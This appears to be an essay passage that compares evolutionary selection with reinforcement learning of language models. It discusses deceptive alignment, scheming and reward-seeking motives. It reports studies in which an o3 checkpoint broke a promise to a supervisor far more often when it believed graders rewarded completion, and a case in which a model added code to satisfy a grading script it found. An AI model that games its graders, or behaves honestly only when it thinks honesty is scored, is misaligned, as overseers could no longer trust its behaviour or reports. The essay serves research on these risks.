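Reinforcement learning involves no births or deaths, but the mathematics of selection still applies if we treat the model's possible answers as the population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work this out for any measurable trait of an answer, such as flattery. Let *s* be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let *ω* be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

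Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*].

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. The first term is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. It is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. The second term covers changes in how much of the trait a given answer has. It is zero for flattery, because a flattering answer stays flattering however the network changes.

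For example, suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and the grader rewards only correctness. By chance, 60% of the flattering answers and 40% of the others are correct. If one training step makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong answer 10% less likely, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 51%, even though the grader doesn't reward flattery itself. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

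They tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with somebody's suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. They measured how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model towards that answer. The covariance closely predicted how this effect changed over 100 training steps.

A motive could spread in the same way. In some attempts a model might reason about what the clinic needs, and in others about what the grader will check. If both kinds of attempt score equally well, the covariance between motive and score is zero and neither motive becomes more common. A motive spreads only if it raises the score or happens to be correlated with something that does.

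Some AI selection is more literal than this. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many copies of a model, drop those whose actions don't earn reward, and carry the rest into the next round. Customers do something similar when they give the next job to the copy that completed the last one.

### Does reward become the goal?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), written before today's chatbots, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce a system with a goal different from the one used to train it. Humans were one of their examples, since evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction but we want many other things. They also described a more troubling possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a system with an unrelated goal behaves well in training so that its developers won't change that goal.

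In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner objected to the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. Reward strengthens the computations that came before it. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may develop a circuit that makes it grab any litter it sees, without any representation of reward. For Turner, reward teaches a learner what to want, which is the role Garson gives pleasure.

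Both possibilities are compatible with how training works. Turner's point shows that a model doesn't necessarily want reward just because reward shaped it, but it doesn't rule out that a model will come to want reward.

### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris give the fullest current account, which provides a common basis for these rival views. They start from the principle that a pattern in a network gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen the pattern. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions would change without it.

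We can apply the principle to a simplified coding model by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. The model's actions determine how many tests its code passes and how well a second model rates it. Those two numbers add up to the reward, which determines which patterns still have influence when people start using the model. We can then place a possible goal anywhere on the diagram and ask whether pursuing it would increase that goal's influence.

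Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in the simplified diagram. The intended motive, which is to follow the developers' instructions, does slightly worse if the grader makes mistakes.

| Motive | Why it scores well | What it might lead to after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward is what decides which patterns gain influence | Doing whatever looks likely to earn reward |
| Scheming for some distant result | The model needs a high score in order to be released and pursue that result | Trying to gain long-term power |
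| A patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater | Together they add up to a high reward | Anything from ordinary helpfulness to serious harm, depending on the patchwork |
| Following instructions | The grader usually rewards it | Doing what people asked |

The scheming model is the closest to a complete egoist. It might help every user perfectly as long as helping was useful to it. Reward-seeking isn't quite hedonism, because reward is a number outside the network, and wanting it is more like wanting descendants than wanting pleasure. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a closer counterpart to the hedonist, a model that aims at certain states of its own network that training has linked to success. They compare those states to happiness in people.

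Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should also take closely related motives seriously. For example, a model might aim to keep its own influence, and would behave differently from a reward-seeker when the two goals conflict. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then train the tendency out of it, while a model that wants to keep its influence refuses.

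A selection argument has to consider how likely a motive was to arise as well as how well it scores. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this likelihood to the prior probability in Bayes' theorem. There are far more possible distant goals than possible forms of reward-seeking, which favours scheming. But a schemer has to work out how a high score serves its goal, and training may favour models that skip this step. This is Schulz's argument about the effort of thinking, and it applies to reward-seeking too, since a model that simply tries to write a good program doesn't have to work out how the grader will judge it.

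Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the behavioral selection model leaves out the history of training. Its diagram therefore won't predict the result if an early accident, such as a penalty for one kind of cheating, stops an AI system from ever trying that kind again. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that the most important omission is reflection, since an AI system that thinks about its own goals might change them.

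### The asymmetry points the other way

Sober and Wilson argue that tracking what matters is more reliable than tracking something correlated with it. This principle supports altruism in parents, because a child's welfare is closer to what selection favours than the parent's own feelings are. Applying it to a model in reinforcement learning leads to an uncomfortable result. It supports reward-seeking, because training selects for reward, and the user's welfare affects reward only through the grader. This application extends Sober and Wilson's argument, which concerns organisms, and isn't a finding about any real model.

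The algebra is the same as for the bacterium. Suppose each task offers two actions and the grader rewards one of them. A model that serves the user has a 90% chance of picking the action that is better for the user, and the grader has a 95% chance of rewarding that better action. A reward-seeking model picks the rewarded action with the probability shown.

| Situation | Reward-seeker earns reward | User-serving model earns reward |
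|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker judges the grader correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 86% |
| Reward-seeker judges the grader correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 86% |
| As in the first row, but the grader is right 99.9% of the time | 90% | 89.92% |

Small advantages can compound over many rounds of training. Suppose reward-seeking guides one attempt in 1,000 at first, and each round multiplies its odds relative to user-serving by the ratio of their scores. Reward-seeking then guides half of all attempts after about 150 rounds in the first row, but only after about 7,800 in the third, and training may well have stopped by then. Real training doesn't follow so simple a rule, but the example shows why a small rate of grading errors can matter a great deal or hardly at all.

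The first possible obstacle to the inference, shown in the second row, is that a model may not have learned enough about its grader. This is more serious than it looks, because graders mostly reward good work. If that is all the model has learned, its best guess about what will score well is whatever serves the user, so seeking reward gains it nothing. The advantage of seeking reward comes entirely from knowing where the grader goes wrong.

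Ancestral parents had no concept of inclusive fitness, but a modern language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning, and it may encounter the same few kinds of grader thousands of times. Sometimes it can also inspect the grader directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that found a grading script among its files and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it.

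A second obstacle is that a model already has something like motives before reinforcement begins. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that a model acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, from pretraining on human writing. A model can have these concepts without being motivated by them, but the essay argues that concepts acquired so early are more likely to structure its motives. Reinforcement might then strengthen a helpful character the model already has. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in training and stresses that much can depend on a model's dispositions when heavy reinforcement begins.

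*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* gives reason to doubt that this protection lasts. Under enough pressure, the reasoning that models write before answering can become harder for people to read and a poorer guide to what the model is doing. If reinforcement only selected among human characters the model had learned to imitate, we would expect the reasoning to stay broadly human.

But availability matters here, as it did for parents, because training can't reward behaviour that a model never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them.

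The third obstacle is a very accurate grader, as in the last row of the table. It removes most of the advantage of reward-seeking but doesn't reverse it. The advantage would reverse only if the user's welfare also affected selection independently of the grader's score. This happens when developers test a finished model on things the grader didn't score and decline to release it if it treats users badly, in which case the screening-off condition fails. However, such checks can also favour a schemer that recognises them.

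Sober and Wilson's case for pluralism also has a counterpart in AI training. A model that mainly wants to serve users could have a few weaker motives that take over when the grader rewards something that isn't in the user's interests. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that intended motives might survive in this way. Such a model would score nearly as well as a reward-seeker. Whether we should be pleased depends on which motive the model acts on when they conflict, as it did with parents who put themselves first.

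### Teaching a model what its grader wants

To test whether parents help their children in order to avoid guilt, a psychologist would ideally take two identical parents, convince one that neglect feels terrible and the other that it feels fine, and compare their behavior. Nobody can do this with parents, but Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did something very similar with language models.

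They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Reward-hacking, by contrast, means getting a high score by doing something the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program in a boat-racing game that went round in circles to collect points. The program was reward-hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model that considers cheating on a test but refrains because a grader might notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

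The researchers made two copies of the same model. They trained one on invented articles, papers and textbooks implying that graders reward one programming style while users prefer another, and trained the other on documents implying the reverse. One pair of styles was for-loops and list comprehensions, two ways of writing the same repeated operation. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style. The grader gap is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points.

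They used this indirect method because a capable model might have suspected a test if the request had stated the grader's preference, and then done what it thought the testers wanted. They also needed more than one copy, because articles about list comprehensions might make any model use more of them. Setting the grader against another party in both directions cancels much of that effect.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes tests of the method on models with known leanings. The researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gap always favoured the party the model had been trained to please. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, against 33 for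 the unmodified version. A second cheating model changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had taken to cheating less thoroughly.

The main experiment used successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during one long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the developer and an invented European regulation. When the researchers set two of those other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little, so it hadn't simply become more obedient to all authorities.

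The next experiment tested something with higher stakes than programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task then turned out to require it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
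|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With about 300 attempts in each condition, the difference between the two gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. The late version almost always kept its promise when it had learned that graders reward honesty, so anyone who saw only that condition would have concluded that the model was honest.

This is stronger evidence about motive than any available for human parents, because the researchers changed the belief itself and left the rest of the model much the same. But the results don't describe the o3 that people used, because the released model went through safety training. The size of the trend also varied between sets of tasks. The researchers treat reward-seeking as something that may depend on the situation, and a model that seeks reward in programming tasks might behave quite differently in conversation.

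A grader gap also can't show whether the desire for approval is ultimate. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means of avoiding changes to some other goal. Either motive would lead it to follow the grader here, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't separate the two. The method also detects only motives that depend on beliefs about a grader. A fixed habit that earned reward in the past, like Stich's sub-doxastic states, wouldn't change in response to new articles about what graders like, so a small gap doesn't establish that a model cares about users.

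The effect may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, but it is a reason to be careful about generalizing from one company's training run. The results might differ because the training differed in length or variety, or because one model understood better what a grader is.

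### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to replace arguments about such differences with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during training, and reports checks on several models and training methods. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same total computing, favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

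As an extreme case, suppose developers have enough computing power for 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, training strengthens a narrow trick for that task 1,000 times. If they spread the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, training strengthens each narrow trick only ten times, but every round could strengthen a habit of working out what the grader will reward.

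*Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a mathematical toy model, reached a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough. The rarer it was at first, the more variety it needed. This suggests that developers could overcome the second obstacle, the motives a model already has, by accident as they add new tasks.

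However, wanting to help the user also works in every environment. The clinic's scheduling program, a translation and a medical question call for different actions, but concern for the person asking can guide them all, just as desire for a child's welfare can guide a parent through hunger and fever. Variety counts against narrow tricks, but it doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over concern for users. Which of those two is favoured still depends on how often the grader rewards something that doesn't help the user, and whether the model can detect those cases.

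This suggests that adding more kinds of task with careless graders should be worse than adding the same tasks with careful ones, even if the model's average score is the same. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on equally varied tasks, changing only how often the graders make predictable mistakes, and comparing the grader gaps.

### Is evolution a good guide to AI training?

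Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put much more weight on the comparison with evolution. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that AI systems won't end up with the goals their developers train for. Selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had children, but it produced people who invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. No observer of early humans could easily have predicted these inventions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI system to develop similarly strange goals, which would look harmless in training but prove disastrous once the system had enough power to pursue them fully.

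Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in essays published in 2023 that this comparison misleads, and that a training run should instead be compared to what a brain learns during one lifetime. Evolution shaped adult desires only indirectly, by shaping genomes, which build brains with certain innate rewards. Each brain then learns for decades. On Pope's view, a person's love of ice cream is easy to explain, because they ate it and found it rewarding. The human genome holds under a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the brain's trillions of connections. Developers, by contrast, adjust a network's connections directly, in response to the behaviour they want.

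Pope seems right about the structure. Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures, which inherited a fixed way of rating their situation and then learned from those ratings, are a better model of humans than a single round of selection. In a training run, the developers' grader takes the place of the inherited ratings. This weakens the argument that training must miss its target by a long way because evolution did.

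Pope's argument about genomes doesn't remove the problem of motive, because learning within a lifetime raises it too. A child whose parents praise generosity may come to care about others or to care about praise. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Pope's whole argument and still point out that a score applies to behaviour, and that many goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

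There are doubts on both sides about what exactly training selects. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began by treating circuits in a network as competing units of selection, but came to think that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is how to tell where one circuit ends and another begins. Parents are separate people, so one parent's motive can outlast another's, whereas the motives in a network share the same connections, and a change that strengthens one may alter the rest. The Price equation avoids this difficulty by counting only answers, and therefore doesn't show what produced them.

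The case of parents also complicates the lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw. A mother who loves her child for its own sake has the wrong goal if the standard is reproduction, and so does a couple who adopt, but nobody who cares about children would want to correct this. A system that came to care about its users instead of its score would likewise have missed the target of its training. The history of parental love shows only that this better kind of failure is possible. The worrying kind is a system that cares about neither its users nor anything else that people value.

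### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would still care about people after becoming more intelligent than us. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to create such instincts technically.

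The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said this was the wrong framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly headed OpenAI in 2023, preferred to aim for cooperative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He described the proposal as a simplified version of his own, which is to build systems that can act only on the objectives people give them, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to humans.

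Li has a point, because a baby has only limited control over its mother. She feeds it when it cries, but she also takes scissors away from it. A system that cared about us as a mother cares about an infant might look after us well while ignoring our instructions. Parental care is also selective, and a mother devoted to her own child may do little for other children.

Hinton's proposal also has to deal with how mothers came to care. Ancestral mothers left more descendants when their children survived, which merely appearing to care couldn't ensure, so selection usually favoured real concern. A developer who tried to train maternal concern would have to score it somehow, perhaps by having people or another model rate how caring each answer seemed. That would reward seeming to care, which a reward-seeker could learn to do very well. To copy the conditions that favoured real concern in parents,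 the developer would have to measure how users fared, possibly months later, which is slow and difficult.

Pretraining might help, since human writing often describes parents who love their children, and a model learns early what such love involves. Developers could then try to strengthen that pattern before heavy reinforcement begins. They could test for success with Højmark and colleagues' method, by teaching one copy of the model that graders reward leaving a user in trouble and another that graders reward helping. If both copies helped equally often, reward-seeking would be a poor explanation of their behavior, although a fixed habit of helping would produce the same result.
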